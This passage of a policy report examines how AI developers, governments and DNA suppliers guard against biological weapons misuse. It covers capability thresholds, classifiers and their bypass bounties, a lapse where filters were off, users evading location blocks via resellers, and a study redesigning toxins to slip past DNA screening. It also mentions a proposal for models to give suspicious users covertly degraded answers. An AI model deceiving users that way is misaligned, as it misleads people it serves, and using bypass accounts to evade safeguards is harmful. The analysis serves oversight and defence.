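The exemption for published information strengthens their case. Under the January 2025 rule, a company would have needed a licence to send advanced model weights privately to one foreign laboratory, but not to publish them. Removing the exemption would mean requiring a licence to publish, which would probably face a constitutional challenge in the United States and would not bind developers elsewhere. Because the best open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones, a control on weights would delay access to a given level of capability rather than prevent it. Even a short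 delay could be useful if governments and companies used it to prepare defences.

The argument is much weaker for models that stay on a developer's servers, because the developer can still cut off access. The order to Anthropic showed how quickly a government can make that happen, but the result was crude because customers who posed no danger lost access too. A narrower control on models' biological abilities would need some way to tell legitimate researchers from everyone else, and the companies would have to operate it.

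Governments can also control specialised data, at least before publication. They cannot recall virus sequences already in public databases, but some of the most useful data for training a dangerous model may come from experiments not yet done. Some biosecurity researchers have proposed restricting access to a small, especially sensitive share of new pathogen data and leaving the rest open. Developers can build a useful tool without such data, as they did with the Evo models. Leaving the data out is a weaker safeguard if they are easy to get, because anyone with a model's weights can train it further on them.

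Such a scheme would conflict with the exemption for basic research, since much of the data would come from universities that expect to publish. Governments would have to decide before an experiment, or at least before its publication, whether the results were too sensitive to share freely. Poorer countries could also object under Article X if the data were useful for vaccines and only a few rich countries could see them.

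Existing catch-all controls are suited to dealing with a single suspicious customer, since they depend on what the exporter knows and not on whether an item is on a list. If governments agreed that access to a hosted model counts as a transfer, a developer that learned of a foreign user's weapons work would have to inform its own government before continuing to serve that user. But this duty would apply only if the developer knew what the user was doing.

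## The limits AI companies set on their own models

AI companies restrict what their models will do for any user, whereas export controls restrict who may receive a technology. No arms control treaty requires the companies to do this. Since 2023 the leading developers have written policies that name dangerous abilities, commit the company to test for them, and describe the protections it will apply if it finds them. This is a private form of non-proliferation, since each company writes its own rules, judges whether its model has reached the threshold, and chooses the response.

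### Where the companies draw the line

Anthropic describes its original policy as a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model exceeded a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold, then the company was to introduce stricter safeguards. Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold called CB-1 for known weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. A second threshold, CB-2, covers novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts such a project would otherwise need. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs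 from leading universities, which could use the model to design, test and spread a new agent without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-class specialists.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two similar levels. A model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a threat without human involvement once connected to laboratory equipment. CB-2 does not explicitly cover this last case, because it is defined in terms of a human team.

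The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a single capability level covering biological weapons. A model reaches this level if it can give people with low to medium resources enough help to add to the expected harm on a severe scale. The company also sets an earlier alert level so that it can prepare protections before a model reaches the main one.

OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic measures CB-2 against the best AI models of 2023. Testing against these fixed baselines gets harder every year because volunteers in a comparison group grow used to newer tools.

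### From test results to a decision

Anthropic's first decision to apply its stricter protections shows how much judgement these policies require. In the planning trial of Claude Opus 4, people using the model scored 63 per cent, give or take 13 points, and people with only the internet scored 25 per cent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) puts the ratio of these scores at 2.53, below the company's threshold of 2.8 for this trial. Every participant's plan also contained critical failures. But the margin of error included 2.8, and Anthropic applied the stricter protections in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out the need for them. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, had a ratio of 1.7 and kept the lighter protections.

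Anthropic now gives the stricter protections to any model that is at least as capable overall as Opus 4. It runs expensive human trials only on weaker models, which might not need those protections. This is a sensible use of money, but it produces little new evidence about how much the most capable models help novices. Anthropic says it is still very uncertain about the real risk, because it does not know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagree about tacit knowledge, and its tests use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

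At the CB-2 threshold, similar uncertainty has led to the opposite decision. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.60 on a test of creative biological engineering, compared with 0.14 for people with PhDs. But when experts used it to plan a difficult virology project, their plans contained an average of 5.6 critical failures. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average of 1.8 or more would be evidence against dangerous ability. In February, the company concluded that the model was below the threshold and the risk was low, "but with substantial uncertainty".

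Anthropic has come to the same conclusion about its later models. In September 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and it also treats the smaller Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 abilities. In November it decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Teams of scientists had used Mythos 5.2 on research problems, including one about bacteriophages. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

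The AI blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that decision but asked what result would have changed it. Anthropic should be able to answer. It chose the figures of 2.8 and 1.8 for particular tests, but its policy says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how close Mythos 5.2 came to crossing one.

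The other companies have also been cautious at the lower level. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. The following month Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its early alert level.

### The protections

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sorts protections into five groups by what they do. Some limit the information a model contains, and others shape how it responds, monitor its use, or control who can use it. The fifth group supports defences outside the company, such as checks on DNA orders.

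**Limiting what a model knows** usually means leaving dangerous material out of its training data. The Arc Institute left out human, animal and plant viruses when it trained Evo 2, and reported that the model performed poorly on them. This protection is useful for models with open weights because it does not depend on the developer monitoring users. Anthropic also removed some data from Claude's training, but thinks a sophisticated attacker with the weights could plausibly undo the effect with further training.

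Leaving data out is also harder for a general-purpose model. The Forum points out that the same knowledge of pathogens supports vaccine research, and that a model may infer something dangerous from individually harmless facts.

**Refusal training** teaches a model to decline dangerous requests by rewarding refusals or showing it examples of them. All the Forum's members use it. It changes the model's behaviour but leaves its knowledge in place, so a cleverly worded request may still get an answer.

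Classifiers are separate AI systems that check requests and answers in real time and block the dangerous ones. Anthropic pays outside testers up to $45,000 for finding a new way to bypass its biological classifiers on a wide range of questions. More than 100 people take part each month. As of February 2026, Anthropic knew of no such method that had circulated publicly since May 2025. It had learned of some privately, and these took longer to fix than it had hoped.

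Anthropic does not claim that its classifiers are perfect. It argues that a novice would need help over weeks or months, so a method of bypassing the classifiers that works only briefly, or makes the model's answers worse, would be of limited use. This is plausible for a long laboratory project, but Anthropic concedes that someone might get a detailed plan in one session and then work without the model.

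Companies can also review conversations afterwards for patterns that don't show in any single message. The Forum lists a more troubling proposal: giving suspicious users slower or subtly worse answers without telling them. This is meant to avoid alerting attackers, who can try something else after a refusal, but a hidden error could mislead a medical researcher whom the system had misjudged.

These protections don't help if someone steals the model. Anthropic said in February that most attackers would find its weights difficult to steal, but it excluded sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from that claim. For CB-2, it recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at RAND's Level 4, which should stop most operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations. The gap in protection against state-backed attackers matters because states are the most likely to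 run well-funded weapons programmes.

The Forum recommends several layers of protection that fail independently, so one catches what another misses. At Anthropic, two layers failed together. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the setting that turned off the blocking also kept the conversations out of every review system. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors could not have screened out even a CB-1 attacker.

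Anthropic later had a Claude model search the conversations. Staff read the 62 flagged transcripts that did not come from the company's own teams or deliberate safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. But Anthropic concluded that other similar failures were more likely than it had thought, and raised its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low".

### Blocked researchers and trusted access

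Strict protections also stop legitimate work. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, because its tests showed the model could give significant help to someone developing a weapon. When a classifier detected a biology question, it sent the user to a less capable model. The company knew this would frustrate doctors, students and researchers, but judged that the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months.

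In August, Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's block on biology requests. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that staff rewrote the classifier's rules after consulting experts, then retrained it to recognise more harmless questions. In the company's tests, referrals to the weaker model fell by about 85 per cent. Patients could now ask about laboratory results, but Fable 5 still did not help with virology, toxicology or molecular design, so it remained unsuitable for professional research. In November, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 40 per cent fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1.

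Anthropic says that the newer safeguards are as robust as the old ones. That could be true, since a classifier that makes fewer mistakes can block fewer requests without letting more dangerous ones through. However, the published percentages measure only how often the system blocks requests. To check the claim, outsiders would also need to know how many dangerous requests get past the old and new versions.

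A vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme may make the same request, so better classifiers cannot solve the whole problem. Developers of live vaccines, for example, must grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. Trusted access programmes address this by vetting users and then allowing them to do work that the public version blocks. Mythos 5.2 is the same model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, and life scientists can apply for it through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program.

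The company was already making exceptions on a smaller scale. By February it had agreed to exempt up to 10,000 users at one large life sciences company and a few hundred other people from its classifiers. It also offered an exempt version to US officials with security clearances. Since November 2025 it has approved individual employees at large organisations instead of exempting everyone who works there.

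Trusted access makes security depend on how well developers vet users. An attacker might steal an approved user's credentials or already work for an approved institution, as the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters did, if the FBI was right. Vetting also favours scientists at well-known institutions, who can easily prove who they are. Some developers also block users in countries under sanctions, which resembles the export refusals that many governments say violate Article X of the BWC. A researcher whom a company turns away cannot appeal to any BWC body.

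### Rules that their authors can change

Anthropic revised its CB-2 threshold in May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" people such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, but it now covers only models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In August, the company reported that its models might give significant uplift to the relevant people but did not meet the new threshold. It may therefore have raised the threshold just as its models were reaching the old one.

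Anthropic says the new wording describes the threat better. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* notes that the company calls the change a clarification. The old wording covered only weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, while the current one also includes weapons that could do comparable damage. But the revision raised the threshold for how much a model must be able to help, which is what the tests measure.

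The practical effect may have been small so far. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions on Fable 5 without declaring that the model had reached CB-2, so its protections went further than the threshold required. However, the company chose to do this and can reverse that choice just as easily.

An earlier revision, in February 2026, made a more fundamental change. Anthropic had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now lists what it will do alone separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the second, stricter list by itself. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The argument has some merit, because one company's restraint does not remove the danger from another's model. But every developer can make the same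 argument, and if all of them do, none will pause. Anthropic has promised to follow the stricter list if it can be confident that its competitors are doing so too, so the promise depends on having some way to check them.

### Who checks the companies

Companies redact their safety reports to avoid helping attackers, so the public cannot fully judge the reports. The February report leaves out parts of the vetting process for exempt users and an entire route by which an attacker might get help. SecureBio reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section.

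SecureBio knew the subject well but was not a complete outsider, because Anthropic had consulted it about how an attack might happen and had used several of its tests. Building such tests is a large part of SecureBio's work (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026, *2025 in Review*). In a small field, the people best qualified to review a company will often have worked with it. Governments could reduce this problem by paying for reviews themselves.

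Outside review can have an effect. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examined the February report's section on automated AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. But reviewers can easily miss what a document leaves out. Anthropic later acknowledged that the February report had not considered the contractor platforms, although their classifiers were off when the report was published.

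Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, to request outside reviews. As thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust did not request one for the August report. A review would have been worthwhile, given what the August report disclosed about the classifiers.

### Open-weight models

A company's safeguards apply only to its own models. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall on its general index of abilities. That index does not measure biological danger, and the lag varies, but RAND's biology tests also suggest a small gap. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed its stricter protections. If the lag in biology is similar, models with comparable abilities and removable safeguards probably became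 available for download within the following year.

Developers can still test open-weight models before releasing them. In August 2025, before publishing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology, to imitate what a hostile user might do. It concluded that even this version did not reach the High capability level, and released the weights. This was the right test because it measured how capable others could make the model. But if a later training method proves more effective, OpenAI cannot recall the weights.

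The Forum accepts that safeguards on commercial models may become obsolete once other developers release equally capable models without them. Until then, the safeguards give people time to prepare defences, as controls on model weights would. They matter more for novel weapons than for known ones, because only the most capable models are near CB-2 and the weights of most of those models remain on their developers' servers.

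### What the law now requires

Several governments have turned parts of these voluntary policies into legal duties. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks since August 2025. The accompanying code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among those that every such developer must examine. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers.

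California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Under the law, these risks include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law.

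The Californian law requires each developer to have a threshold, publish it and keep to it, but does not set a biological threshold itself or require a company to withhold a dangerous model. Each company decides what to commit to in its framework, and can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that breaks its commitments can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

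Anthropic (2026) has a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode has criticised the compliance framework as weaker because it contains no binding rules on how the company uses its models internally. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports this criticism and another, that a draft federal bill from Anthropic would override significant parts of state law. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework of proposals for governments that includes mandatory testing for catastrophic risks, outside evaluators and continuing disclosure. A federal law with those duties could be stronger than California's if the evaluators could examine the company's systems as well as its reports.

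## Detecting and reporting suspected weapons work by users

An AI company that screens requests for dangerous biology also learns about the people who send them. In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that might have served a biological weapons programme. It believes no private company had published such evidence before. It could not tell in any of the five cases whether the research was hostile.

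### The five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Much of the report deals with other abuses, such as hacking, propaganda, surveillance and fraud. In the biological cases, the scientists or their suppliers had bypassed the controls that block users in certain countries from Anthropic's models. The company's terms exclude China, Iran and Russia, among others, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research*.

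The most detailed case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could make it spread more easily and escape immunity. Such research can lead to better vaccines and treatments. But the applicants, though apparently civilians, planned to do it at a military research institute.

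Because of that link, Anthropic investigated further, even though the classifier had blocked every exchange. The company traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. The platform concealed where its customers were and used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, and told government authorities and the affected AI companies what it had found. The operator returned within days. Claude later helped edit papers from the same chikungunya research. The papers described the changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function, which could be an accurate description or a disguise. Anthropic inferred only that the scientists had gone beyond writing a proposal.

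The other four cases varied a good deal:

- A researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers confined the work to its weakest models, and the company judged that the help was mainly clerical.
- A customer of another reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour. It concerned orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, and proposed to weaken a virus by removing a gene. The classifiers allowed it.
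- A researcher with state support built a catalogue of venom toxins and a system for designing new ones. The declared aim was to find painkillers and other drugs.
- A researcher redesigned toxins on a computer for a national research programme, and told Claude to keep some of the descriptions vague in quarterly progress reports.

The classifiers did little to stop the toxin projects because Anthropic had designed them mainly to keep novices from making known weapons. The company concluded that no classifier can reliably detect a user's intentions in such technical work, and that it should offer the most advanced biological abilities only through trusted access.

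Anthropic named no institution or country in the biological cases. It did not claim that the scientists meant harm, and it feared that identifying them could put them in danger. But in the conventional weapons cases, it named China, Russia and Yemen and linked one user to China's Academy of Military Sciences. One likely reason for the difference is that states can legally build rockets and drones, while saying that a state laboratory is working on a biological weapon means accusing its government of breaking the BWC.

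Other people described the findings with less caution. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon. The same article, Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, quoted Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, who called the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Anthropic had also checked 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. McPhillips's CNN article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, described all 35 as potentially concerning.

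### From suspicion to a finding of breach

Four ideas are easy to run together in cases like these:

- A *suspicion* is a reason to look more closely. A blocked request or a false location can be enough to create one.
- *Evidence of intent* bears on what the work is for. A message about attacking people would count, and so would a plan to load an agent into a weapon.
- *Attribution* means establishing who is responsible. An investigator must identify the person or institution behind an account, and then decide whether a government answers for what they did.
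- A *finding of treaty breach* is a judgement that a government has violated the BWC.

In all five cases, Anthropic had suspicions and some evidence of who the users were, but no clear evidence of hostile intent. More signals of the same kind would not have helped much, because each had an innocent explanation. Scientists in a blocked country must hide their location to use Claude for anything, including cancer research. Armies lawfully develop vaccines, and a progress report may be vague to protect a patent or an unpublished result. Several such signals together justified an investigation, but Anthropic could not tell from them what the research was for.

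Anthropic argues that a lack of open hostility proves little. In its view, people who announce a wish to kill are usually amateurs, while a sophisticated programme would make its requests look harmless. It cites Biopreparat, the Soviet organisation that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive. The history supports this argument, but it also makes suspicion very hard to dispel, since honest research looks harmless too. Even a full record of what a scientist believed might not reveal what the scientist's superiors planned.

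Identifying who is behind an account from user data is difficult because a reseller's account may contain the work of a dozen unrelated customers, and users can lie about who they are. In one of the report's conventional weapons cases, a user claimed to be a manufacturer in the American defence industry, but Anthropic judged that the person was connected to a Chinese manufacturer. In another, a team building a drone swarm claimed that Russia's defence ministry was funding it. Anthropic could not confirm this and concluded that the team members were probably freelancers.

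If the affiliation in the chikungunya application was genuine, the work would be fairly easy to attribute legally to a state, because a military institute is normally part of the state and its work counts as the state's. A university project is harder to attribute, because a research grant alone does not make the work the government's.

A government can be responsible for research that is lawful, so finding a breach would require evidence about the programme itself: what the laboratory made, in what quantities, what else it was working on and who would receive the results. A company that sees only the text on its own servers cannot collect that evidence.

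### Where a company's report can go

OpenAI refers some users to the police. Its software flags conversations in which someone seems to be planning to hurt others, and the employees who review them may contact the police if they see an imminent threat, according to Gizmodo. The company's standard was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted by Michael Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor.

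This standard suits a planned shooting better than a biological weapons project. Someone trying to make a biological weapon might work for months or years, and the risk might not become imminent until the weapon was ready. A company could therefore apply the standard correctly and still not report the user when a report would be most useful.

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT since the previous summer how to make biological weapons or poisons. Some received step-by-step answers that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell the authorities. Some of the users were presumably curious or writing fiction, and the published reports do not show how many had a serious plan.

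OpenAI has since reported more users. It used to refer 15 to 30 cases a year to law enforcement, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, which summarizes another Wall Street Journal article. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), citing a company post, reports over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The two figures may not count the same things. OpenAI has not published a breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the referrals concerned biology, but it has promised a fuller report in early 2027.

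When the suspected sponsor is a government, local police cannot investigate their own state's secret programme, and a report to them could endanger the scientist. An intelligence service in the company's own country is more useful because it can compare the lead with purchases, satellite images and informants' accounts. But that service also serves its own government's interests, and may keep the lead secret for years or use it selectively. Anthropic has not said which authorities it told.

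Companies can also warn each other about suspicious users, which makes sense when a platform switches between several firms' models. But one company's mistaken suspicion could lock a scientist out of all the leading models without a chance to explain their work to any of the companies.

Only governments can use the Biological Weapons Convention's procedures. Consultation under Article V suits an ambiguous lead fairly well, because a state can ask about a laboratory without alleging a breach, and the other state can explain what the laboratory does. The other state can also answer evasively, because Article V does not give anyone the right to visit the laboratory.

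A state that accuses another in a complaint to the Security Council under Article VI is expected to supply all possible evidence. Transcripts from an AI company would be weak evidence. The accused government could call them forged, or dismiss them as the product of a foreign company with its own interests. To answer, the complaining state might have to reveal how the company identified the users, which would help others avoid detection. Any permanent member of the Council could still veto an investigation.

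No international body is responsible for receiving companies' reports. The BWC's Implementation Support Unit has no mandate to investigate them, and the Secretary-General's Mechanism accepts reports only from UN member states and only about the use of weapons. If a company's own government does not act on a lead, the company can publish it, as Anthropic did. But without the name of an institution or country, readers cannot question the government concerned.

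### Whether companies should have to report

American law does not generally require AI companies to tell the authorities about users who ask about biological weapons, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but a user's suspicious research does not by itself count as one. In *Anthropic report*, a commentary on the five cases, the physician Gounder (2026) stresses that Anthropic acted voluntarily.

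The main argument for a duty to report is early warning. Governments usually learn of weapons programmes from defectors, intercepted goods or recovered equipment, often years late. An AI company may see a project while the scientists are still writing the grant application. In the toxin case, the researcher shared details with Claude while trying to keep them out of progress reports. Few inspectors would obtain such information, and current rules allow a company to close the account without reporting what it learned.

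Supporters of a duty to report can also point to a shooting in Canada. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged violent conversations by a user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. About a dozen employees reviewed them, and the company banned the account but did not tell the police, as Van Dort (2026) recounts in *Closing the Reporting Gap*. In February 2026, the user killed eight people. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that Canadians expected companies to pass on credible warning signs promptly, according to Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). However, the police already knew the shooter well, according to Diab in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, so a report might not have changed much. Diab also argues that companies lack the context to judge whether a threat is real.

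A 1976 ruling by the Supreme Court of California provides a legal model for such a duty. The court held that a therapist who has good reason to think a patient seriously endangers an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. In *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, Lior (2026) considers whether this reasoning extends to AI companies. She notes that a duty might be easier to justify for them than for therapists, who owe their patients strict confidentiality. But AI companies have hundreds of millions of users, while therapists see dozens of patients, and the companies' reviewers are not clinicians. Suspected weapons work is even further from the 1976 case because it rarely has an identifiable victim, and none of Anthropic's five scientists is known to have threatened anyone.

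American rules on child sexual abuse material show what a workable reporting duty needs. Companies must report this material to a national clearinghouse, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page records 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. The system can handle large numbers of reports because the material is illegal and every company knows where to send it. Biology has no equivalent system. A question about a virus is usually lawful, and its meaning depends on who is asking and why.

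Privacy is a serious objection to a legal duty to report, because a company can report only what it has read and kept. Some of Anthropic's business customers use services that do not store their conversations, and the company now argues that providers need to retain some data to detect misuse. A reporting duty would strengthen that argument, but it would hurt hospitals and drug companies with good reasons for secrecy. A company might instead store less to avoid the duty. Lawmakers would therefore have to decide what companies must keep as well as what they must report.

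Wrongful accusation could do more lasting harm. After the 2001 anthrax letters, the FBI spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, a scientist who had nothing to do with them. Officials publicly called him a person of interest, and in 2008 the government cleared him and paid a settlement worth more than $5 million. If an AI company secretly gave the name of a scientist abroad to an intelligence service, the scientist might lose a visa or a research partner without learning why, and would have little chance of compensation.

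A broad duty to report would make such mistakes more common. If companies faced penalties for failing to report but none for reporting too much, they would report every doubtful case. Emily Laidlaw, a Canadian specialist in cybersecurity law, told the radio station CKOM that reporting every suspicion was "just not workable". A narrower law could require a report only when a user states a hostile purpose and seriously tries to get help, and a qualified person has reviewed the conversation. A confidential, voluntary channel to a specialist agency would be better for ambiguous research like that in the five cases. The agency could look for other evidence before anyone treated the scientist as a suspect.

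Discrimination by nationality is harder to avoid. Anthropic's 30-day check covered only institutions linked to adversarial states, so it could not find similar work elsewhere. A scientist at an American military laboratory who proposed the same experiments might have qualified for trusted access. Weber defends unequal treatment by arguing that Russia, China and North Korea are still developing biological weapons. If he is right, an institution's country is relevant evidence. But it reveals little about any one scientist, and the BWC's prohibitions depend on the purpose of the work. It would be fairer to give weight to an institution's military role and the content of the research than to a user's nationality.

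Companies also have their own interests in what they report. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn, according to *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press article carried by WDBO. In its report, Anthropic recommended trusted access, which it offers, and accused Chinese competitors of copying its models. These interests do not mean the five cases are false. Weber and Susan Monarez, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reviewed the report before publication, but reviewing a report is different from examining the conversations behind it.

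Outsiders can check other kinds of company report more easily. When OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian propaganda, the operations had left articles and front organisations in public view, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). A conversation about a grant application leaves no such public evidence. A law requiring companies to report suspected weapons work would therefore need to give an independent body access to the underlying records.

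Reporting might also drive the most careful users elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that hostile users may turn to several AI models at different stages of their work. The chikungunya platform already did this automatically, and one of the weapons developers in Anthropic's report used Claude alongside a model running on an internal network. Nobody outside that network could monitor or report conversations with the internal model. The scientists in the five cases still went to considerable trouble to reach Claude, presumably because they found it better than the alternatives. Companies will keep receiving such leads as long as their models are better, but they will receive fewer as open-weight models catch up.

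## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A design on a computer cannot harm anyone until somebody makes the physical material, and many laboratories order their DNA from specialist firms. These firms see the same order whether the design came from Claude, an open-weight model or a published paper, whereas an AI company can monitor only its own users. AI developers therefore regard DNA suppliers as well placed to stop a biological weapons project.

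Automation is bringing design and testing closer together. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a project in which OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The system tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of producing a standard protein from $698 to $422 per gram. People still had to keep the laboratory running, and automated laboratories need physical materials just as other laboratories do.

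### How suppliers check an order

Concern about synthetic DNA predates the current generation of AI. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. In the mid-2000s, private groups wrote software that suppliers could use to check orders voluntarily. Some suppliers later formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose common protocol covers both customers and the sequences they order.

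Screening software compares each sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. The supplier also checks whether the customer looks suspicious, then fills, delays or refuses the order, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. A match does not prove that anything is wrong, because vaccine developers order pieces of dangerous viruses and many harmless genes resemble genes found in pathogens.

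For this reason the supplier needs to know who the customer is and what the DNA is for. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, guidance from the preparedness office of the US health department, recommends that suppliers verify that everyone who receives a "sequence of concern", one linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, is legitimate. It also recommends that all parties keep records when they transfer such material. The customer check resembles the BWC's general purpose criterion, since a supplier can properly sell the same DNA to one buyer and refuse it to another.

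Comparing sequences works well when a threat resembles something already in the database. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* warns that AI could redesign a sequence so that it no longer resembles known threats but keeps its dangerous function. The alternative is to predict what a sequence does, for example by estimating the shape of the protein it encodes and comparing that with the shapes of known toxins. This could catch threats that aren't in any database. However, biologists often cannot predict function reliably, and stopping every order with an uncertain prediction would delay a lot of ordinary research.

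Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and their colleagues tested the weakness of sequence comparison in a study published in *Science* in October 2025. They used openly available AI tools to redesign 72 harmful proteins into more than 70,000 variants, and ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs. The programs recognised the natural proteins well but varied widely on the redesigned ones, and the weakest let most of them through. After developers updated the software, the programs flagged on average about 97 per cent of the variants that seemed most likely to still work.

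The study took place entirely on computers. As the Hindustan Times notes, the researchers did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous, and the developers released their fixes before the paper appeared. Many of the redesigned proteins would probably have failed in a laboratory. The 97 per cent figure comes from testing particular programs against particular design tools, so it may fall as the tools improve.

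Wittmann and colleagues withheld the sequences and the most sensitive details of their methods from publication and gave them to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit in Geneva that checks who is asking and why before it releases anything. This lets other specialists examine the work without putting a test set for evading screening on the open internet. It is also a form of trusted access in which a non-profit, rather than an AI company, vets requests.

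AI may help the suppliers too. A startup called Radical Numerics says its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. If the claim is true, the model would be useful for DNA machines that laboratories run offline.

### The American policy of November 2026

In April 2024 a US government framework made federal funding for life sciences conditional on buying synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened their orders. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records that a presidential order in May 2025 told officials to revise or replace the framework. Under the original version, suppliers would have had to start checking for dangerous functions as well as familiar sequences in October 2026. Less than two weeks before that date, Ram (2026) complained in *New DNA Screening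 Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government still had not issued the guidance it had promised on how to do this.

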